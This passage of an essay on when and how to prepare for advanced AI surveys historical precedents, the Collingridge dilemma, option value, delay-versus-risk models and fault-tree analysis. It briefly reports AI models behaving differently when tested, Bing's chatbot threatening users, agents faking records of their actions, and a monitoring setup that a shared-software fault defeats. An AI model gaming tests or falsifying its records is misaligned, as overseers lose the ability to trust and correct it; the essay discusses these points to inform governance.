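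The complaint about hype is still current. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He didn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thought it was very harmful as the main way of talking about AI. Nordmann had likewise accepted thought experiments, which philosophers take seriously "enough to generate insights" without believing them.

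Nordmann also suggested a way to tell a reasonable extrapolation from a fantasy, which is to check whether the vision underlies research that someone is currently funding. In 2007 hardly anyone was paying to build superintelligence. Several of the world's richest companies now are, so his test now counts against his own example, and their vision deserves scrutiny.

### Lazar's technological horizon

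The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts much of this criticism and thinks people can anticipate anyway. Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives four conditions under which it is especially worthwhile:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. The gap between a discovery and its use throughout society could be short.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
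4. People have some means of influencing the outcome beforehand.

Lazar considers the speed of AI's progress and the range of its outcomes beyond serious dispute. The length of the gap between discovery and use is more contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that it is long. Lazar replies that the companies conducting or funding the most advanced AI research also own or control the computer systems that every part of society depends on, so an update can bring a new model to billions of people. Google's original search algorithm took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users, but by 2010 a new method for predicting clicks could go from a research conference to 700 million Facebook users within months.

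AI differs most from nanotechnology and cloning on the fourth condition. The designers of an AI agent can adjust how it behaves, whereas ethicists could advise a government on whether to allow human cloning but could not adjust the procedure to suit human values. This ability also reduces, but does not remove, the *Collingridge dilemma*, the problem that people know least about a technology when it is easiest to change.

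Lazar cites research on discrimination by machine learning as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers showed early on that carelessly designed systems would treat disadvantaged minorities unfairly, and they proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that research might have feared, and Lazar credits the researchers. That is plausible, but exaggerated fears could also explain the difference. The researchers were also studying systems that already existed, so the case supports acting early more than acting before there is anything to study.

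According to Lazar, people can usefully look ahead as far as the *technological horizon*, the limit of the possible worlds they can understand reasonably well from what they know now. Plausible extensions of today's AI, used in a society with roughly today's institutions, fall within this horizon. Beyond it, speculation has few constraints, and people can do little about a purely hypothetical machine short of stopping all AI research.

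Within the horizon, Lazar recommends that researchers stop predicting how everything will turn out and instead assume a capability, place it in the world as it is, and ask what hazards and opportunities would follow. For example, suppose that AI agents learn to use a computer as well as a competent person does. A few large companies control the platforms on which most people would use such agents, so the agents would tend to concentrate power further in those companies. Lazar answers the charge of determinism by saying that this analysis identifies a pressure that designers and lawmakers can resist, not a certain outcome.

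Lazar dismisses the charge of hype too quickly. He says that conditional projections cannot plausibly feed hype, but Nordmann's complaint was that audiences forget the condition. Lazar is more persuasive on distraction, where he says that whether concern about one problem takes attention from another is an empirical question. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less concerned about AI's present harms. That is reassuring about the public, though it doesn't show how governments and funders divide their money.

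The hardest case is transformative AI, because Lazar's definition of it includes capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He argues that preparing is feasible if transformative AI will arise from systems relevantly similar to today's and the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. Lazar thinks both conditions hold, because he sees a real prospect of transformative AI within a decade, probably from the companies that lead now.

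LeCun would answer no to the first question, so the 2017 disagreement has narrowed to whether advanced AI will develop from language models. The second question is a bigger problem for Lazar than he acknowledges, because transformative AI will probably arrive in stages, and the early stages may change the institutions that people expected to stay fixed while they planned for the later ones.

Even so, some of the work he suggests needs little foresight. One can examine the future a company says it wants. A laboratory may, for instance, promise a safe and obedient superintelligence without considering how citizens would keep control over it. One can also list the assumptions that would fail. Political theory, for example, assumes that persons are roughly equal in ability and depend on one another, so it has little to offer a society that includes persons who can copy and merge themselves.

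Governments have adopted a more modest version. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies to AI an anticipatory governance framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The framework's five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Strategic intelligence includes a public monitor of AI incidents, which officials search for weak signals of future trouble, and exercises in imagining the longer term. The framework relies mainly on noticing changes early and adjusting quickly, and Perset and colleagues describe many of the efforts so far as nascent.

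### Drexler's design-ahead

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described *assemblers*, molecular machines that would build almost any structure by putting its molecules together in a chosen order. Nobody could make one then, but Drexler thought engineers could use known physics and chemistry to design things that only future tools could build. He called this "design-ahead".

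If engineers used this method to finish their designs before the first assembler existed, the assembler would make them all buildable at once, and the world would have little time to adapt. Drexler's best-known worry, which he called "gray goo", was that self-copying machines might escape and consume the living world. He therefore wanted people to design defences in advance too, along with sealed laboratories for the first dangerous experiments.

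Drexler expected assemblers within decades, but nobody has built a general-purpose one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that they were impossible, because a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that his designs needed no such fingers. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that no one could yet reliably predict how fast or accurately such systems might work. Meanwhile, "nanotechnology" came to mean mostly new materials and very small particles. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* complained in 2007 that no field had ever faced such intense scrutiny so prematurely. *Against nanoethics* used Nordmann's argument against those who wanted to prepare the economy for the abundance that assemblers would bring.

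The hazard also shrank. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-living, self-copying machines, so nobody had to build the kind that might get out of control. This could be seen as a success for early analysis, or as evidence that people had spent eighteen years worrying about an unnecessary machine.

Design-ahead can show that the laws of nature permit a technology, but not whether or when anyone will find a practical way to build it. Drexler's book did much better with a technology that already existed on a small scale. It described a worldwide network of linked documents three years before Tim Berners-Lee proposed the Web. The method is harder to apply to superintelligence, because Drexler could rely on established chemistry, and there is no comparably established science of minds from which to design a superintelligence or a defence against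 one.

### Szilard and the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard came nearer than almost anyone to preparing for a technology before it existed. In 1933 he realised that if a nucleus struck by one particle gave off two, the process might spread and release enormous energy. He applied for a patent on the idea the next year, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. Wellerstein notes in *Atomic Patents* that Szilard did not yet know of nuclear fission, the splitting of the nucleus that makes a bomb possible.

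In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilard predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

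Leo Szilard learned of fission in January 1939. He pleaded for secrecy, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

Szilard and his friends nevertheless persuaded the Columbia group to delay its papers and got British and American colleagues to co-operate. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused because they believed in open science and feared losing credit and funding, and because a mistaken American press release had convinced them that the secret was already out. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate helped prompt official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps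 in the Soviet Union.

The second attempt went better. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia withheld the result under pressure from Szilard. German scientists mismeasured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. By the summer of 1940 American physicists were censoring all their fission research without any government order.

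Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was more doubtful. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons. She also found that the letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard arranged with Albert Einstein led to a committee, but that this committee does not appear to have caused the American programme's later acceleration.

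Szilard's case is a partial answer to LeCun. Szilard was right about the danger even though he had the wrong mechanism, and his plan for secrecy did not depend on the mechanism. But his efforts before 1939 achieved almost nothing. Secrecy worked once physicists knew which measurements mattered and withheld those.

### Asilomar in 1975

Tegmark's 2017 conference met at Asilomar, a place already famous for scientific caution. Molecular biologists had gathered there in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared they might create new diseases, for example by making gut bacteria that cause cancer. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines whether the 1975 meeting was a good precedent for work on AI safety.

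The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA faced a problem similar in some respects to that of advanced AI. The risks were new and hard to assess, and a bad enough mistake would have left no chance to learn from it. But Grace found no sign that the participants had prepared for anything fifteen or more years away. The experiments they discussed were already possible, and some were waiting to go ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, knew of nobody who had foreseen the sudden improvement in technique that caused the alarm. Many of the field's most respected scientists also led the effort, whereas in 2015 AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk.

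The biologists had halted certain experiments in 1974, and everyone observed the moratorium although no one could enforce it. The conference replaced it with rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and deferred a few altogether. The main American funder of medical research made the rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that. The rules did improve safety in laboratories, where newcomers to the field had been handling microbes carelessly. They also let the scientists keep control of regulation, which Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, regards as the meeting's real legacy. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

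The precautions might not have worked if the danger had been real. Grace gives the example of a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month until better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. The organisers had also relied on weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier than expected.

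### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem was a flaw in technology that already existed. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned of this in print in 1971. Most organisations did little until the 1990s, then spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide on repairs.

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though there were some real failures. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. The economist John Quiggin and other critics noted that countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, fared about as well, and concluded that much of the money was wasted. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that others had paid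 for.

Engineers knew the Y2K deadline to the second, and they could confirm the flaw by setting a computer's clock forward and watching programs fail. People preparing for superintelligence have no comparable test. The dispute over Italy shows how hard it is to judge prevention even afterwards, since the record looks much the same whether people averted a disaster or none was coming.

### What a few famous cases can show

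People remember these episodes because they make good stories about foresight, so they are a poor sample. Grace treats Asilomar as a single data point and notes that its main actions look effective partly because observers picked them out afterwards as important. The cases show that a physicist can foresee a weapon before anyone knows how to build it, and that competing scientists can all keep to a voluntary pause, but they don't show how often such efforts succeed.

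These cases are also weak evidence for starting decades ahead. Bemer's warning came twenty-nine years early and Szilard's eleven, but most of the useful work came within a few years of the event, when people could say exactly what might go wrong. That fits Lazar's advice to stay within the horizon better than Tegmark's to begin thirty years ahead, although early warnings may have prepared people to act later in ways that are hard to trace. A fair test would start by listing the dangers that serious people warned about in, say, 1986, regardless of what happened next. The list would include Drexler's runaway assemblers and many dangers now forgotten.

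## When to act and what to leave for later

Most of the useful work on nuclear secrecy and the year 2000 problem came late, when people knew what they were dealing with. Waiting that long works only if the technology is still easy to change by then, and David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, thought it often would not be. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

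Collingridge gave the example of cars. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust, so they could do something about it. Nobody could have predicted the car's larger effects on cities and health with enough confidence to restrict it. By the time those effects were clear, people had arranged their homes, jobs and shops around driving.

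Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find and correct cheaply, rather than try to predict better. For example, he preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options available to avoid relying on any one. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) adds that the dilemma comes from human decisions and institutions, so people can make it milder or worse.

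By this standard AI is developing badly, because a few models now underlie applications in medicine, finance, education and many other fields. Collingridge's remedy also helps only with mistakes that people can correct, and the worry about superintelligence is that people might not be able to recover from the first serious mistake.

### The evidence dilemma

The current version of the problem is the *evidence dilemma* that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers,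 but it makes no policy recommendations.

Collingridge assumed that people would learn about a technology's effects as its use spread, but that is less certain with AI. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, problems during training and internal test results. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models can more often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Tests can miss problems even when models don't do this. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as other models on standard benchmarks.

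The law is also slow to adapt. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation.

One response is to address some risks now and leave others for later. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers accept that developers can't wait for conclusive evidence before acting to prevent severe harms. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) But they put off risks that depend on capabilities nobody has yet seen signs of, because early measures would rest on little evidence and might backfire. They expect to notice these risks in time as long as safety research speeds up alongside AI.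 This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it depends on developers noticing new capabilities when they appear, and OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing in 2026.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers a reason to lean towards acting early. In complex systems, the cost of delay often multiplies, while the cost of an early safeguard usually just adds up. Suppose a problem costs $1 million to fix today and the cost doubles every year. Fixing it in five years will cost $32 million, whereas a needless safeguard that costs $1 million a year will have wasted $5 million. This comparison assumes that safeguards stay cheap. But rules can accumulate and outlive their purpose, and many people blame badly designed regulation for making nuclear power too expensive to replace coal.

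#### Demanding too much evidence first

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and said that policy must rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence can stop people from ever getting the evidence.

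They argue that the evidence that reaches lawmakers is already skewed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. For instance, it is fairly easy to stop a model from insulting a group of people, but much harder to detect the subtler associations it still makes about them. A good safety record can also mean only that a disaster has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch.

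Casper and colleagues show that today's calls for more evidence are worded very similarly to those of the tobacco industry's defenders in the 1960s and of later climate sceptics. But the tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because by 1965 the industry was denying strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas much of the disagreement over AI concerns harms that have not occurred. Some of the companies that regulation would affect are also among those warning about these harms. Still, a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, as it was for tobacco, which is a reason to check who is making it and why.

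Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process regulation*, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. They list fifteen process measures for AI, including registering the most advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks.

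They answer the objection that this would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it. To those who object that the information might lead to heavier regulation later, they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people. Both answers are reasonable, but someone also has to be able to use what the companies hand over. METR's investigators at OpenAI already had more material than they could read, and a regulator receiving fifteen kinds of report from every developer would have far more.

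### What waiting is worth

Economists have a precise account of when it is better to wait. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. Owners who preserve it can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, called *option value*, which comes from keeping the choice open until more is known. The same year, Claude Henry showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages and ignore what they might learn later will make irreversible choices too often. Both results hold even if nobody dislikes risk.

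Suppose building a new AI system now yields a benefit of 100 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.05. On average this is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. Waiting a few years reduces the benefit to 90, because people go without it in the meantime. The value of waiting depends on how likely it is to reveal a disaster that would otherwise happen, since the developers can then cancel the project and lose nothing.

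| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Build now | 45 |
| Wait, and discover every disaster beforehand | 85.5 |
| Wait, and discover half of them | 60.5 |
| Wait, and discover none | 35.5 |

Delay helps only if people use the time to learn. They don't have to learn much, since waiting is better than building now if it reveals more than 19% of the disasters. False alarms raise this threshold. If the tests detect half the disasters but also reject more than about 18% of the safe systems, building now is better.

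The case for waiting also depends on the loss being irreversible. If the developers could shut down a failing system after losing only 100, building now would be worth 90 on average, which is more than waiting could achieve even with perfect foresight. This example illustrates Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, and shows why he and Tegmark can both be right about different technologies.

Arrow and Fisher's example doesn't explain how the owners learn, only that they do so while the land lies untouched. AI developers learn a good deal by building, so they might learn very little during a delay that halted all research. Anyone who calls for a pause needs to explain what researchers would learn during it and whether they could learn it with existing systems.

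### Precaution and its opposite

Rules of thumb for acting without such numbers mostly concern who has to prove what. The best known is the *precautionary principle*. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio environmental summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A much stronger version, which Wildavsky called "trial without error", requires proof of safety.

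In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the strong version of the precautionary principle because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They are more favorable to the European Union's version, which weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting, and to using the principle only against catastrophes. But they point out that the benefits of powerful AI might be just as extreme as its dangers, since it might help prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

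Max More, a philosopher who helped found transhumanism (the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology), proposed the *proactionary principle* in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. They must rely on science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that would be lost, and keep any restriction in proportion to the danger. More also wanted irreversible or lasting harms to take priority over temporary ones.

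In the example of the AI system, More's principle would probably allow a delay, because supporters of the delay could show that it was likely to do more good than harm. The strong precautionary principle would forbid building the system until the 5% risk had fallen to zero, which might never happen. The European version and More's would give much the same answer when people agree on the figures. They differ when nobody can establish whether the risk is 5%, 50% or 0.05%, which is roughly the situation with superintelligence. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof, and who should have it depends on whether people could recover from being wrong.

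### What delay costs

The loss from waiting in that example was invented. Bostrom has tried to estimate the actual loss, and his answers differ enormously depending on whose interests count.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars in our part of the universe to support vast numbers of people, so each second of delay in getting started loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion human lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total welfare should put safety far ahead of speed. Many people don't accept the argument's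 premise that a possible life in the distant future matters as much as an actual one.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery and will soon die without it.

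His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everybody, doing so lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

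These figures compare launching now with never launching, and the more realistic choice is when to launch. With each year of waiting, roughly one in forty of the people now alive lose their chance of a longer life, but researchers gain time to reduce the risk. The table uses Bostrom's assumptions to work out the best delay, starting from a 50% risk of catastrophe and counting future years of life equally with present ones.

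| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth.

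Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study. Progress would be fast for the first few weeks or months, then slower for about a year. Under many of the settings he considers, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it into wide use. In a version with safety tests, the best plan has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is another case of option value, and as Bostrom notes, the option to wait helps only if those in charge let the results change their decision.

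In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its calculations in favour of speed even though they assume away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that the paper examines one part of a fuller moral view, and that Bostrom would not endorse that part on its own. According to a note introducing the paper online, Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left this out for length.

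That omission matters a great deal because the 2026 model treats human extinction as no worse than the separate deaths of everyone now alive, and gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Many people who have no interest in settling the galaxy still care whether their grandchildren will have children. The expected burst of safety progress is also open to doubt, since it assumes that a very capable system will behave in tests as it would in use. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had already learned to fake records of what they did.

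The best date differs even among people who accept the model. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher one. A company's leaders may therefore choose a risk that most of the public would refuse.

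#### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off with money in place of medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he supposed that using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year, and asked how long society should use it before stopping. He valued a year of life at six times a person's annual consumption.

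Suppose each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should then keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra income declines. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, the best time to stop is after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer but have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off somewhat faster, which many economists think is more realistic, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a risk of about 4%.

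The two cases differ almost only in the shape of a curve that economists cannot measure at such incomes. Jones (2016) showed why the curve matters. As people grow richer, another television is worth less to them but another year of life is not, so a rich society may do best to accept slower growth for the sake of safety. However, Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in the 2024 model rises greatly if AI also makes people live longer. The basic model also leaves out learning and assumes that society can switch AI off at any time and keep the gains.

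### What later people and machines can handle

Another argument for delay is that superintelligence, if it is safe, could solve most of the other problems it raises better than people can now. If it isn't safe, those problems won't matter. On this view, the only thing people need to prepare now is a way to make AI pursue the goals they give it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think this is partly right. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, so progress would accelerate sharply once AI's effort matched that of humans. If the last hundred years had happened at ten times the speed, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

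Such a decade would bring what they call *grand challenges*, developments that force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. Examples include new weapons of mass destruction, seizures of power with the help of AI, and the question of what rights digital minds should have. Some preparation for that decade can wait. There is little point in spending more today on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later for the same reason. They would not postpone work on a challenge in the following cases:

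- **It arrives before the help does.** A group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country. A later and wiser superintelligence could not restore the balance, because that group would control it.
- **The rules are being settled now.** Countries are already forming norms on autonomous weapons and on the use of outer space, and the last major space treaty has lasted nearly sixty years.
- **The solution takes years whatever the technology.** Treaties, elections and the education of officials may not go much faster with better advice.
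- **People will agree only while they don't know who will win.** The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits of superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share.

People can also influence what kind of help AI will provide and who gets it. For instance, developers could decide in advance what a system should do if a president orders it to violate the constitution. Officials could learn to use AI before an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing on a signal that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads is a slightly different measure, but it has risen so fast that anyone who wants to agree on such a signal should probably do so soon.

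The argument has several weak points. It depends on a long chain of extrapolation of the kind Nordmann distrusted, and if organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there will be time for ordinary trial and error. It also runs into the early half of the Collingridge dilemma. People who write rules for digital minds now, before anyone knows whether such minds can suffer, may lock in a mistake for sixty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's best proposals avoid this by postponing decisions. One is an agreement not to send probes to settle other stars until people have had time to think about it, a small version of the "long reflection" that some philosophers want before any permanent choice.

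The bargain between rivals is harder to defend. A promise made before the race is valuable only if the winner has to keep it afterwards, and a state with superintelligence might be impossible to compel. They concede that making such promises credible is very difficult and hope that AI will help. They also want to "empower responsible actors", which every side can accept because each considers itself responsible.

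### Keeping the choice to regulate

Winter and Bullock apply the idea of option value to government. They think transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that it will need some government oversight because of its military uses. Governments also need years to hire experts and set up secure ways of sharing information. Winter and Bullock therefore argue that governments should build that capacity now and avoid heavy regulation unless the need for it becomes clear, an approach they call *radical optionality*.

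Their objection to regulating early is that governments predict technology badly. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made almost irrelevant. SB 1047 might have become outdated even faster. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. A regulator could have updated the $100 million threshold much faster than a legislature.

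Most of the measures they favour resemble Casper and colleagues' process regulation. They want companies to report on their most advanced models, auditors to check the reports, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also want better security against theft, government salaries high enough to attract experts, and rules that take effect only if a stated condition is met. They see little burden in this. An abandoned American rule, for example, would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because it would have removed options without replacing them. The US Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 in 2025.

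The budget makes the plan radical. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount, because they think even a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost. This is hard to reconcile with their criticism of the precautionary principle. They doubt that a small probability and enormous stakes can justify restricting AI, because the stakes are enormous on both sides, but the same doubt applies to spending.

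Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a regulator with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and that a government may turn its powers against its opponents. So they want elected politicians to supervise the regulators, and they deliberately leave emergency powers off their list. They cite the US Department of War's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, in which they thought the government was misusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish a company over a contract. Testing models and protecting whistleblowers give a government much less power to abuse.

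A more serious difficulty is deciding when the need for heavy regulation has become clear. Winter and Bullock observe that institutions take years to build, but laws also take years to pass, and by then companies and voters may depend on the technology. Their best answer is rules that take effect only under set conditions, because legislators can settle the argument before the emergency. Someone still has to choose the conditions and detect when they occur.

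Some options also expire while a government prepares. Once a developer publishes a model's *weights* (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it), people can copy and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. To keep the option of restricting a dangerous model, a government may therefore have to restrict its release before knowing how dangerous it is.

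## Finding out in advance what could go wrong

A government that wants to restrict a dangerous model before its release needs a way to tell what harm the model could do. Engineers in older industries face the same problem, and they look for hazards as well as accidents. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a car that follows another too closely is in a hazardous state, but it crashes only if the car in front brakes hard. The driver behind can't control the car in front but can keep a safe distance, so it makes sense to address the hazard.

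### Three methods

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, then work out how each failure would affect the whole system. They then decide which failures need attention.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual written for NASA, gives the example of two amplifiers that carry the same signal in parallel. Each fails once in 1,000 uses. Nine in ten failures leave one amplifier dead, which does no harm because the other still works. One in twenty is a short circuit, which disables both. The rest are of various kinds, and the analysts cautiously assume that these also disable both. A tenth of each amplifier's failures are therefore critical, and a single fault will disable the system about once in 5,000 uses. From this, the designers know to work on short circuits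 first, even though dead amplifiers are 18 times as common.

In FMEA, analysts consider one failure at a time, so they can miss accidents that require two failures together. The handbook also warns against "mistaking form for substance", which happens when a team fills in the table without thinking about the machine.

*Fault tree analysis* works in the opposite direction. Analysts pick one accident and ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach simple events whose likelihood they can estimate. They join causes with an OR if any one of them is enough, and with an AND if all of them are required. According to NASA (2018), Boeing and Bell Labs developed the method around 1960 to study launch systems for nuclear weapons.

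Suppose a company puts three safeguards between an AI agent and the outside world: a filter on its commands, a program that monitors it and a person who approves what it does. Each safeguard fails once in 100 uses. All three receive the agent's commands through the same piece of software, which once in 1,000 uses lets a command past without showing it to any of them. The tree for the accident "a harmful command gets through" has two branches, joined by an OR:

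- All three safeguards fail separately. This branch is an AND, so its probability is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.
- The shared software fails, which has a probability of one in 1,000.

The total is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.001001. A designer who overlooked the branch that contributes 0.001 would think the system is a thousand times safer than it is, and would probably spend money on the wrong improvements.

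| Change to the system | Chance that a harmful command gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that uses the same software | 1 in 1,000 |
| Make each safeguard ten times more reliable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Make the shared software ten times more reliable | 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers call it a *common cause failure* when several parts fail for the same reason. A spare valve may fail along with the original because both have the same defect, or because the same mechanic installed both backwards. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that copies of an AI model share its defects, so a company that uses one copy to check another has less protection than it seems to have.

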